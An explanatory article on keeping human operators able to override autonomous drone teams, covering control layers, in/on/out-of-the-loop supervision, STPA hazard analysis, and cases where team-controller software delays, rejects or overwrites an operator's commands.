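# Human oversight of autonomous drone teams when the operator cannot override the team controller

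## The operator, the team controller and the aircraft

A drone team is a group of unmanned aircraft that work together on one mission, usually supervised by one person or a small crew. Such teams are used in defence, search and rescue, and infrastructure monitoring. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, defines a swarm as at least three platforms with a shared objective and one command authority. Software plans for the group and flies each aircraft, while the human operator watches and steps in when something looks wrong. However, the operator's commands normally reach the aircraft through the planning software, so if that software fails, rejects a command or responds late, nobody may be able to redirect the team.

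Designers put software in that position mostly because human attention is limited. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave at least one operator per vehicle as the baseline for military drones. Its CODE programme then demonstrated one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. *GURU* (2026), which cites both, describes the aim as moving the human from continuous piloting to setting intent and constraints, handling exceptions and giving authorization. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cite early studies in which one operator could control only four or five vehicles but supervise about twelve. Speed is another reason. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*,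 recommend a supervisory role where human decisions may not come fast enough, and steadying a small aircraft in a gust is such a case.

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rule would have "flight coordinators" give high-level commands through automated systems instead of steering the aircraft. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the responses, reports that commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under regulatory review since July 10, 2026, and has a statutory deadline of December 7. The objection is probably stronger for a single aircraft than for a team. A skilled pilot can take manual control of one drone,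 but the others carry on as before while that pilot flies it, so a backstop for a team has to include a command that works on all of them.

### Three layers of control

Suppose twelve small drones are searching a wooded valley for a missing hiker, and one operator supervises them from a ground station with a map, a status list and camera feeds. This example is invented, but research systems come close to it. In *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025), a single operator configures and supervises several low-cost drones from a ground station that combines their data into one 3D model. The developers had not yet tested the system with real first responders.

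Johnson and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a US Army analysis centre, divide control of such a team into three layers. The operator, at the top, supplies the mission intent and has to make sure that the system's actions still match it. In the valley, the intent might be to search the stream first, keep clear of the power line and finish before dark.

The team controller (which the MIT analysis calls the fleet controller) is the software below the operator that plans for the whole group and assigns tasks to each drone. It divides the valley into twelve sectors, matches drones to sectors and sends the plan to the operator, who approves or denies it. If the operator approves, the team controller sends the tasks to the aircraft.

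Each aircraft carries a vehicle controller, or autopilot. This bottom layer controls position, attitude and trajectory, runs the camera and carries out the assigned task. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue test platform with one aerial and one ground vehicle. The platform uses the ArduPilot autopilot software for this layer and connects it to the operator's ground station through the MAVLink message protocol.

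Information travels back up the same ladder. Motors and sensors report to the vehicle controller, each vehicle controller reports its health and status to the team controller, and the team controller gives the operator a combined picture of the fleet. Say that the battery of drone 7 runs low:

1. The vehicle controller on drone 7 reports the charge to the team controller.
2. The team controller works out a new plan, in which drone 7 goes home and drone 8 takes over the rest of its sector.
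3. The plan appears on the operator's screen, and the operator approves it.
4. The team controller sends one new task to drone 7 and another to drone 8, and the two vehicle controllers fly them.

The MIT diagram shows no direct link, in either direction, between the operator and a vehicle controller. The operator acts on a mental model of the fleet that is based mostly on information from the team controller. A fault in the team controller can therefore block a command and also leave outdated information on the screen, so the operator sees no reason to send one.

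An override is a human command that takes precedence over the automation's decisions. The override path is everything that has to work for the command to take effect: the interface, the software, the radio link, and the operator's authority to give the order. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich similarly list the parts of a swarm as a command layer, communications, the platforms, coordination algorithms and the operator interface, and stress that a failure in any one of them can affect the whole system.

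In the valley search, the team controller runs on a computer at the ground station. This makes the control *centralized*, which Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich define as a central node gathering information, making decisions for the whole swarm and issuing commands that the units execute. Under *decentralized* control, the aircraft share the decision-making, and the group's behaviour emerges from exchanges between neighbours. The team controller would then be a set of rules running on all twelve drones at once, and the operator would have no single place to send a correction. Hybrid designs make mission-level decisions centrally and leave low-level behaviour to the aircraft. The boundary is loose, since the German paper also allows units in a centralized swarm to make their own decisions within broad command parameters. The paper rates centralized control as easier for a human to oversee.

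### In, on and out of the loop

An operator's power over a drone team can vary greatly with what the software does when no human command arrives, even if the operator and the screen stay the same. Engineers usually describe this difference by saying the human is in, on or out of the decision loop.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define this causally: the process cannot produce a decision without the human's contribution, so they call the human a gate. *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a working example in which a group of drones carries a load together. The software generates and displays the trajectories, and the drones can follow them only after the operator confirms. Hobbs and Li consider this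 arrangement suitable for separate decisions with plenty of time between them.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person supervises and can change what it does. Baum and Laux call this human a switch. One of their examples compares two neighbouring levels on an older ten-level style of automation scale: at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the operator's radio fails, drones that need approval start no new actions, while drones with a veto window go ahead as soon as the window closes.

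A *human out of the loop* may give some guidance at the start, after which the system observes and acts independently. Hobbs and Li see a use for this where regular communication is impossible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines a similar concept, "autonomous operation", as one in which the aircraft operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene. A drone that flies itself while a pilot can still stop it does not meet that definition, although most engineers would call it autonomous.

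One person often holds several of these positions at once. The valley operator might have to confirm every possible sighting of the hiker from the camera feed before the team reports it (in the loop), while the team controller redistributes sectors on its own unless the operator objects (on the loop). Each label therefore describes the operator's role in a particular decision, and readers learn little from calling a whole drone team "human-on-the-loop" unless they know which decisions the label covers.

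Supervision from on the loop also differs by when the human can act. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich take over three kinds from Baum and Laux:

- *Synchronous* supervision means that the operator watches continuously and can intervene in real time, for instance by stopping drone 7 as it heads for the power line.
- *Asynchronous* supervision means that the operator reviews what the system did, periodically or after it has finished an action, and changes only what it does next. The valley operator reads the flight log in the evening and widens the spacing for tomorrow.
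- *Anticipatory* supervision means that the operator sets limits before the system starts to decide. The operator draws a no-fly zone around the power line before take-off.

For Baum and Laux, supervision is synchronous if the human can still intervene before the decision takes effect, so even a slow review counts as synchronous if the plan is held back until the review is complete. Of the three kinds, only synchronous supervision can change a particular decision during the flight. For missions where failure could kill people, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want a human on the loop, ideally in synchronous control.

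Anticipatory supervision closely resembles ordinary system design, since every design choice also limits what the machine will do later. For Baum and Laux, the most important difference is that the human supervisor can inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the limits while it is in use, so a limit that nobody can revise is part of the design.

Their definition of on-the-loop supervision requires that some human intervention could in fact prevent or modify the decision. If the team controller is the only route to the aircraft and it has stopped passing on commands, the operator is no longer on the loop, even if the manual describes the role that way. Baum and Laux point out that effective oversight requires both a working route and a person with the information, capacity and authority to use it.

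### What the operator can order

Interventions range from approving or rejecting a proposed plan to ending a flight. The table orders them by how much of the automation's decision each one replaces.

| Intervention | In the valley search | Normal route |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny a plan | The operator rejects a plan that leaves the stream until last | Team controller |
| Change constraints | The operator closes the airspace over a helicopter landing site | Team controller |
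| Reassign a task | The operator sends drone 7 to check a red jacket | Team controller |
| Hold | All twelve drones hover where they are | Team controller, sometimes direct to each autopilot |
| Recall | All twelve drones return to the launch point | Team controller, sometimes direct to each autopilot |
| Fly one drone by hand | The operator steers drone 7 under the tree canopy | Direct to the vehicle controller, where the design allows it |
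| End the flight | The operator orders an immediate landing or stops the motors | Direct to the vehicle controller, where the design allows it |

The commands in the first three rows have to pass through the team controller because it contains the plan. A hold or a recall could go straight to the autopilots, since an autopilot can hover or fly home unaided. But if the team controller does not register the hold, it may send the next task to a drone the operator has just stopped. A single "hold all" button therefore normally works through the team software.

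Flying a drone by hand takes a stream of steering inputs to that one aircraft, which a plan for twelve drones does not supply. Ending a flight also acts on each drone individually, through its motors or landing routine. Whether either command can reach the aircraft by a separate route depends on the system. In the load-carrying project, the operator can order the drones to hover, land or shut down from a handheld controller, but this device connects by Bluetooth to the ground station, so even the shutdown command needs a working ground station. In the abstract MIT model, the operator has no direct route to the aircraft and can only state mission intent and approve or deny plans.

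Real interfaces divide the list differently. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, name four typical interventions: making a new plan, overriding a decision, reverting permissions and taking temporary control. Reverting a permission counts as changing constraints. For example, a drone that could switch from searching to tracking by itself would no longer be allowed to. Their search system, DroneResponse, also prompts the human to intervene, with a blinking "Needs Manual control" message when a drone needs a pilot in an emergency.

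A direct command may still pass through software before it reaches the aircraft. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) argues for a run-time check on whether a requested manoeuvre is admissible, given the surroundings, the vehicle's capabilities, the mission, the airspace and the rest of the team. Such a check makes sense because a stronger intervention is not always safer. For example, stopping a drone's motors is about the strongest order an operator can give, but if the drone is above a road, it falls onto the traffic.

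### Uncontrollable teams and abandoned missions

*Loss of controllability* is a state in which no command available to the operator can bring the team to a safe state in time. It is distinct from *loss of control*, the aviation term for an aircraft departing from its intended flight, and either can happen without the other.

If a propeller on drone 7 breaks and the drone spins into the trees, there is a loss of control of that drone, but the other eleven in the team still respond to every order. European rules for straying aircraft are based on the aircraft's position. They define a flight geography for normal operation, a contingency volume outside it where contingency procedures apply, and a ground risk buffer in case the aircraft leaves both.

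Suppose that a rescue helicopter approaches the valley. The operator orders a hold and then a recall, but the team controller has frozen after sending out its last tasks, and the ground station has no other route to the autopilots. All twelve drones continue along their search lines, stable and well inside the flight geography. The team is uncontrollable even though no aircraft has suffered a loss of control. A repair that restores the recall command after the helicopter has arrived does not change this, because the operator could not recall the drones in time. The team would also have been uncontrollable if the helicopter had turned away by chance.

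*Unplanned mission abandonment* means that the team stops, returns or lands before finishing its task, without a human deciding that it should. A fallback usually causes this. Fallbacks are pre-programmed actions, such as hold, return or land, that start when the system detects a fault or a lost link. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe a common one, in which the autopilot flies the drone back to its launch point when the battery drops below a set level or the signal disappears. The team has abandoned the mission if a radio relay on the ridge fails and all twelve drones return with half the valley unsearched, but not if drone 7 alone returns on a low battery and drone 8 takes over its sector.

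A deliberate abort may produce the same flight paths as an automatic return, but in a deliberate abort a person has judged that this particular search should end. For example, the operator sees a thunderstorm coming up the valley, decides that the search must stop and recalls the team. Choosing the battery threshold and the lost-link rule is a sort of anticipatory supervision, but whoever chose them was setting general rules and knew nothing about the hiker.

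Abandoning a mission is more than an inconvenience, even when the aircraft get home intact. Johnson and colleagues list failure to complete the mission as a separate hazard that can lead to loss of life as well as loss of the mission. Both losses can occur together, for example when twelve drones turn for home while above a hiker they have not yet found and the operator has no command that will send them back.

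## How hazard analysis finds a missing override path

An operator can lose command of a drone team even when every part works as specified. For example, the team controller's program may finish each plan before it reads new commands, so a recall has to wait, or a return-home rule may trigger at the battery level its designers chose. Older hazard analysis methods, such as fault trees, assume that accidents result from failures, so they can miss such cases. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on commands. The analyst diagrams who can command what, works out how each command could be dangerous, and looks for causes, which may be a broken part, a design mistake or a person with wrong information.

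*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft accident that resembles the drone problem. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate a landing. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, and the software did not register the landing and blocked the pilots' correct command to activate the reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The handbook attributes the accident to the system's design, since no individual component had failed.

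### The four steps, applied to a drone team

In 2021 Johnson and colleagues applied STPA to an abstract model of one operator supervising several drones. The results apply widely because the model does not describe any particular product, but a designer has to check each one against the real system.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The study lists three: loss of the mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and loss of or damage to the aircraft or equipment. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. The paper gives three examples:

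- H-1: the drones do not complete their mission objectives and tasks.
- H-2: a drone loses its structural integrity.
- H-3: the drones violate separation standards, by flying too close together or too far apart.

A hazard has to be something the designers can influence. In the valley search, a drone flying too close to the ridge is a hazard, but the ridge itself is part of the environment.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with a box for each controller. Arrows pointing down are commands, arrows pointing up are feedback, and a higher box has authority over a lower one. Each controller has a process model, the information it uses about whatever it controls (for a human, a mental model). A command arrow means only that the designers intend to provide a way of sending that command, which may still fail to arrive or be disobeyed.

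In the published diagram, the operator can only state mission intent and approve or deny plans, and none of these commands goes directly to the aircraft. Yet the operator is responsible for keeping the system's actions consistent with the mission objectives. Leveson and Thomas recommend comparing each responsibility with the commands available to fulfil it. Here, the comparison shows that the operator receives reports on the fleet's health and status but, after approving a plan, can respond to them only by sending new intent and waiting for another plan. The handbook warns about this kind of flaw, in which feedback goes to someone who cannot act on it.

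According to the paper's introduction, operators may have to override the automation and return to lower-level control, which could overload them. The diagram contains no command for doing so. A first STPA diagram leaves out detail on purpose, so this omission does not show that real drone teams lack an override. But if designers built a product from this diagram without adding anything, the operator would have no command that takes precedence over the plan.

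In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, the flight crew can by contrast bypass the automatic brake controller by switching it off and braking by hand. The handbook allows the arrows for such commands to skip a level. It also says that in a strict chain of command, the top controller may react more slowly and depends more on the controller in the middle. In a drone team, the middle controller is the team controller.

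**Unsafe control actions.** In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

1. The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives the command when it is harmful.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

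A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. For the command "approve", the study lists three operator errors: not approving a good plan, approving a bad plan, and approving a plan so late that it no longer fulfils the objectives. The fourth type of error does not apply because an approval has no duration.

In STPA, analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the system has a safeguard against it, because they assume the worst case, in which the safeguard also fails. A separate stop button for the drones would therefore not justify leaving a faulty hold command in the team controller.

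The last step is to develop loss scenarios, which explain how the hazards could occur. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe command, for example because it has outdated information. Others start from a correct command that the system carries out badly or not at all. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds cases where the controlled process does not respond as expected. An override that is lost inside the team controller is a correct command that is never carried out, so an analyst who stopped after the table of unsafe control actions could miss it.

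The full MIT analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One question is which controller must ensure that a command is still appropriate if time passes between approval and execution. Johnson (2021) presents the analysis at thesis length in *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*. The totals come from a very simple model and do not show how many of the scenarios would occur in a real fleet.

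### How an approval comes too late

The paper works through three scenarios for one unsafe control action, an approval that comes after the plan has stopped being a good one.

In one of them, the operator does not know that a plan has become urgent. The plan could wait when the team controller sent it, but the mission or the environment has since changed, and the system has no alert for this. Suppose a proposed detour around a landing site is waiting on the valley operator's screen, below a routine battery swap. A helicopter then takes off for that site, but the two requests still look equally important. Johnson and colleagues recommend an alert for any task that becomes time-sensitive, but do not specify its form.

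In another scenario, the team controller revises its plan faster than the operator can review it. If the operator needs twenty seconds to check a plan for twelve drones and a new plan arrives every fifteen, each plan is replaced before the operator finishes checking it. The paper calls this a perpetual cycle of reviewing. It can happen even if each revision is better than the last and the software meets its specification.

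The recommendation for this case is that the system must not enter a state in which the operator cannot provide input because the drones perpetually update the plan. This covers only one cause of lost input, so it does not give the operator a general right to intervene. Designers who want an override path need to drop the last clause, so that the rule also applies to a frozen program or an overfull command queue. They also need "input" to mean more than approving and denying, since denying a new plan does not stop drones that are still flying the old one.

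In the remaining scenario, the operator approves the plan in time, but it no longer fits the mission when the drones carry it out. The paper gives five possible reasons:

- The design lets the operator approve plans in advance or for a long period.
- Interference or a degraded system delays the commands on their way to the drones.
- The operator cannot modify a plan after approving it.
- The team controller generated a plan that the drones cannot carry out.
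- The system does not detect changes that make an approved plan invalid.

The third reason matters most for an override, and the first makes it worse. If the valley operator approves a one-hour search at take-off and cannot modify it, the operator can veto the search before the flight but cannot influence it for the next hour. The design would still count as having a human in the loop for the approval.

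STPA requires the analyst to repeat the analysis for every change, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, designers could stop the endless reviewing by freezing each proposed plan until the operator has read it. The drones would keep following the previous plan in the meantime, and the delay would be dangerous if that plan crossed the helicopter's path.

### Adding an override to the diagram

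The following worked example, which is not part of the MIT study, adds a third arrow from the operator to the team controller, for an "override" command. The command suspends the current plan for all twelve drones in the valley and replaces it with a hold that lasts until the operator releases it. Because the command has a duration, all four types of unsafe control action apply.

A rescue helicopter is flying to a landing site in the valley. The table uses the study's hazards but extends H-3 to cover the distance between drones and other aircraft.

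| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not provide "override" when the current plan leads drones through the helicopter's approach path | H-2, H-3 |
| Provided | The operator provides "override" when drones are already in the approach path, so they stop there | H-2, H-3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator provides "override" too late for the drones to stop before the approach path | H-2, H-3 |
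| Stopped too soon | The operator releases "override" before the helicopter has landed | H-2, H-3 |
| Applied too long | The operator keeps "override" in force after the helicopter has left, until the batteries run low | H-1 |

The second row shows that a hold is not enough. If the drones are in the helicopter's way, the operator needs an order that moves them out of it.

In one scenario leading to loss of controllability, the operator notices the helicopter and sends the hold in time, so none of the entries in the table has occurred. But the team controller reads new commands only after it finishes a plan. A weak radio relay makes two drones drop out and rejoin every few seconds, and each change restarts the planning. The hold stays in the queue while the screen displays "Hold sent", which the operator takes to mean that the drones are stopping. When the map shows that they are still moving,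 the operator orders a recall, which joins the same queue. The operator has no other way to reach the autopilots, and the drones fly into the approach path.

The relay is weak, but the team is uncontrollable because of the order in which the software does its work. The operator makes a mistake because the message shows only that a command was sent, not whether anything happened. According to Leveson and Thomas, controllers commonly assume that an earlier command succeeded, especially when they receive no feedback on it. An analyst could derive two constraints from this scenario: an override must take effect while planning is still in progress, and the screen must distinguish a hold the operator has sent from one the drones are carrying out.

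**A scenario leading to unplanned abandonment.** The operator sends the hold, the drones stop, and the helicopter lands and later leaves. The operator turns to the camera images, expecting the hold to release automatically after five minutes, as it did in an earlier version of the software. This version does not release it, so the twelve drones hover until each one's battery falls to its return threshold and it flies home. Half the valley remains unsearched, although the operator only wanted to pause the search.

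This scenario starts from the last row of the table and results from an outdated mental model that the display did not correct. Restoring the five-minute limit would prevent the abandonment. But if the helicopter arrived late, the hold would expire during the landing, which is the hazard in the row above. A countdown to the first battery return would probably be safer because it leaves the decision with the operator.

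A designer might now redraw the override as an arrow straight from the operator to the autopilots, so that the hold would no longer have to wait for the planner. But each autopilot would then receive orders from two controllers, so the design would have to specify which order prevails and how the team controller is notified that its plan has stopped.

### Two controllers and one drone

The basic STPA table examines one controller's command at a time, although a command is often dangerous only in combination with what someone else is doing. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends the method to such combinations. Kopeikin, who also worked on the 2021 drone study, calls the extension STPA-Teaming. It looks systematically for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority between controllers. The valley search could produce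 all four:

- *Gap:* the operator has finished flying drone 7 by hand, but the team controller still lists it as manually flown. The drone has no current order from either.
- *Overlap:* the operator orders drone 7 to stay above a possible sighting while the team controller orders it to the next sector.
- *Transfer:* the operator hands drone 7 back, and the team controller resumes a task from before the helicopter arrived.
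- *Mismatch:* the operator has the duty to keep the drones away from the helicopter, but only the team controller can change their routes.

In the MIT diagram, the operator is responsible for what the fleet does but has little power to change it during a flight.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) shows how to search for unsafe combinations of commands. Suppose two controllers, such as the operator and the team controller, can each give or withhold two commands to drone 7, "stay" and "move on". That makes four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst looks for contexts in which each combination would be unsafe. One combination is the overlap described above, and another is the gap, in which neither controller gives either command. Eight further cases concern timing, for example when one controller ends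 its command before the other starts its own.

If *n* controllers can each give *m* commands, there are 2 to the power of *n* × *m* combinations. Three controllers with two commands each make 64 combinations. Fourteen controllers (the operator, the team controller and twelve autopilots) with the same two commands would make more than 268 million. Nobody can review that many by hand, so Kopeikin's procedure groups the combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

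The extension also provides nine patterns of collaboration that analysts can check for causes. Some fit drone teams well, such as those in which controllers share authority or pass it to one another, members join and leave, or the connections between members change during the mission. A drone that loses its link and rejoins ten minutes later combines several of these patterns, and its last orders may no longer match the group's.

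Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a case in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one case and from the person who developed the technique. At least one other person at MIT has since used the method. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applied it to laser links between aircraft and identified ways poor coordination could break the connection. Leveson supervised both theses.

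### Role confusion in the Valkyrie course

Most of this work concerns designs on paper, so observations of people commanding real drone teams are valuable. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) analysed a certification course for Valkyrie, a reconnaissance drone system. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs the Valkyrie programme. Their method, STPA-Coordination, examines nine elements of working together, including authority, communication and predictability. It is a different extension of STPA from Kopeikin's.

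The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. Operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks, monitored the drones and interpreted what they found, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The simulator and the real system had the same interface. The workload was much lighter than in the twelve-drone search in the valley, so problems that appeared in the course could easily be worse in a larger drone team.

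The researchers found three main problems:

- *Role confusion.* Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly while they were switching roles. This contributed to delays in carrying out tasks.
- *Alert overload.* Automatic messages such as "new detection" usually helped, but with several drones in the air there were sometimes too many of them. Operators missed signals or responded late.
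- *Unclear automatic behaviour.* The fallbacks worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery. Operators were unsure, however, which sensor the system would give priority to and whether a drone would continue with its task.

The role confusion weakened the override path, which includes the authority to give an order as well as the equipment that transmits it. If the vehicle operator calls out that drone 2 must land and the mission operator takes this as advice, the order is delayed even with a perfect radio link.

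Even if a drone's fallback is reliable, an operator who does not know whether the drone will continue its task after an interruption may send an unnecessary command or wait for it to resume a search it has dropped. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show each task's status and who has command authority. They also recommend filtering alerts by priority and using scenario-based training that includes dynamic adversaries.

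The evidence for these findings is limited to two practice sessions before the examination, both on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the operators completed the other in reduced visibility under low cloud. The detailed STPA analysis covers only the second. The paper does not report how many operators took part, and it describes how often problems occurred with words such as "occasionally" instead of counts. Its conclusion attributes improved predictability and clarity of authority to the new design constraints and training measures, but the paper does not compare operators with and without them. The study is good evidence that these problems occur in live flying, but it gives little indication of how common they are.

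### No probabilities and no proof of completeness

STPA does not calculate how likely a scenario is, so a rare failure and a weekly one appear on the same list. This is awkward for anyone who has to approve a drone team or pay for its safety features. The designers of the MIT system would have 65 recommendations and no obvious way to decide which to address first. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they can lead to, but the three unsafe approvals in the published table would rank equally, because they all trace to the same three hazards and so to all three losses.

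Defenders of STPA reply that the missing numbers would not be trustworthy anyway. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for systems that differ from earlier ones, especially in their use of software. Past data describes the older systems, and people usually build new systems because the old ones are no longer good enough. In the handbook's example from 2013, two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that the cells would vent once in ten million flight hours.

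In its slides, MIT PSAS (2024), the MIT group that promotes the method, also rejects attaching probabilities to STPA scenarios afterwards, because none exist for problems such as design errors. It suggests setting priorities by how well people could control or mitigate a problem. This would suit drone teams. A hold command that waits in a queue with no alternative route would rank above an outdated plan that the operator can still cancel, regardless of how likely either is.

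The argument against numerical estimates is convincing for the queue scenario, since nobody can estimate the frequency of a software flaw that nobody has noticed. It is weaker for the relay on the ridge, because an operator can count how often that link drops out and use the result to decide whether to buy a second relay. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods still hold, or nearly hold, for simpler electromechanical equipment. A sensible safety case would use measured failure rates for radios and batteries, and STPA for the commands the radios carry.

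The other limit is that STPA has no test to show that a table of contexts, or a list of 130 scenarios, is complete. The handbook states that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete", but this applies to the categories, and filling them in still depends on the analyst. In the worked example, someone had to think of the helicopter before it could be included in the table.

According to the handbook, in every comparison made, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 message on a system-safety mailing list, describes how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson applied Alloy, a tool for checking formal models, to an example from Leveson's own book and found points that the STPA analysis had missed. A member of the message writer's research group then applied a third method and found points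 that Jackson seemed to have missed. The handbook's claim can still be true, because Alloy is not one of the traditional methods it covers, but the case shows that a second method can add something to a finished STPA.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defends STPA by pointing out that the older tools assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. That is a good reason to use STPA, but it does not show that STPA finds everything. A missing override is particularly easy to overlook because the third step takes its commands from the diagram, so a command that nobody has drawn gets no row in the table. The analyst has to notice the gap while comparing responsibilities with commands, or find it later in a scenario such as the one where nobody can modify the plan after approval.

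## Where a human command is lost inside the team controller

In the valley search, three rescuers on foot have started to climb a cliff in the sector where drone 7 is flying. They cannot hear one another over its rotors, and a collision could knock someone off the rope. The operator wants to order drone 7 out of the area with a single command. The interface has to offer that command, the software has to accept it and keep following it, and the radio has to deliver it to the autopilot. Even then, the team controller may send another drone to the cliff.

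In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) looked for failures of this kind in a search-and-rescue system they had built for several drones. They used fuzz testing, which runs a program with many varied inputs to find the ones that make it misbehave. The inputs were human actions, such as changing the flight mode or pressing the switch that stops the motors. Almost all the tests flew one simulated drone, so they are better evidence about the software on each aircraft than about team planning.

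### From the screen to the aircraft

The simplest failure is that the interface has no command for what the operator wants to do. If the operator can only approve plans, deny them or recall the whole team, they can move drone 7 away from the climbers only by recalling all twelve drones, which ends the search.

An extra switch on the handheld controller could also lead a pilot to give up manual control by accident. In the system that Chambers and colleagues tested, the controller had a switch for "offboard" mode, in which a drone follows its autonomous software. They report that a drone in this mode no longer responded to the handheld controller. In another of their tests, though, the pilot used that controller to switch a drone out of offboard mode, so the mode switch may still have worked when the steering sticks did not.

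Some interfaces offer the command only before the operator approves a plan. In the scenario from Johnson and colleagues, for example, nobody can modify an approved plan. The operator can exclude the cliff with one click at take-off, but the climbers arrive twenty minutes later, when the button no longer works.

Safety settings can have the same weakness. In spring 2023, one of the HIFuzz team's drones crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, during a test flight and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet. Before the flight, the pilot had not set what the drone should do if it crossed the boundary. The pilot had also left the throttle in the wrong position, lost track of where the drone was heading and reacted late. Chambers and colleagues consider it short-sighted to blame the operator for such accidents, since a good design should allow for normal mistakes. Mistakes have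 more chances to occur in a team because somebody has to choose these settings for every drone.

Even when a command is available, a validity check may reject it. Suppose the software rejects any change that leaves more than 5% of the valley without a drone. Emptying one of twelve equal sectors would leave about 8% uncovered, so the screen displays "Invalid command". The rule protects the search from careless changes, but it also blocks an operator who wants to interrupt part of the search on purpose. A mode lock can also block a command. If drone 7 is tracking a possible sighting, for example, the software may reject any new task for it until the tracking ends.

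Some team controllers deliberately filter operator commands, for instance to keep a drone from hitting a cliff when the operator orders it to leave an area. The risk of a collision is a good reason to change the drone's route, but not to leave it where it is. When the controller rejects a command, it should therefore report why and offer a route out that it would accept, such as climbing before turning away.

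The software may also accept the command and then overwrite it:

1. At 14:20:00 the operator orders drone 7 out, and it turns away from the cliff.
2. At 14:20:10 the team controller starts its next round of planning. Its records still list the cliff sector as drone 7's task.
3. At 14:20:12 the team controller sends drone 7 that task again, and the drone turns back.

Each time the operator repeats the order, it will last about ten seconds, because it changes what drone 7 is doing but not the record the software uses to plan.

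Chambers and colleagues observed a similar conflict one layer down, between a pilot and the autonomous software on the drone. The software did not recognize that a human had intervened, which led to what they call a "tug-of-war". In three of their tests, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, as it should have, another flew back to its launch point, and the third crashed while the pilot and the software worked against each other.

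The paper compares this with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The causes differ, however. The airliners' software acted on a wrong value for the aircraft's angle to the airflow, so correct sensor data would have prevented the conflict. Preventing the drone's conflict would have required a way for its software to register that a human had taken over.

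A confirmation can also mislead the operator, as "Hold sent" did in the helicopter example. Suppose the team controller stores the order for drone 7 and displays "Command received", but the relay on the ridge drops the message, so the drone stays above the climbers.

The system in the HIFuzz tests passes messages between people and drones through a broker, a program that receives each message and forwards it. A receipt from the broker shows only that the broker has the message. A ground station could distinguish four stages: the team controller has stored the command, the radio has sent it, the autopilot has accepted it, and the drone has left the area. Only the last stage matters to the climbers, and the ground station can check it against the positions the drones report. If the latest position is forty seconds old, the screen should show that too.

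### A hazard catalogue and its limits

Designers can start from an existing catalogue of hazards for small unmanned aerial systems (sUAS), which Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) compiled in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*. They argue that traditional safety analysis concentrates on system-level hazards and pays little attention to those that involve or originate with the user. They collected hazards from the literature, arranged them in hazard trees, and used them to identify the points where a human interacts with the system, the relevant mission modes, and the factors that contribute to each hazard.

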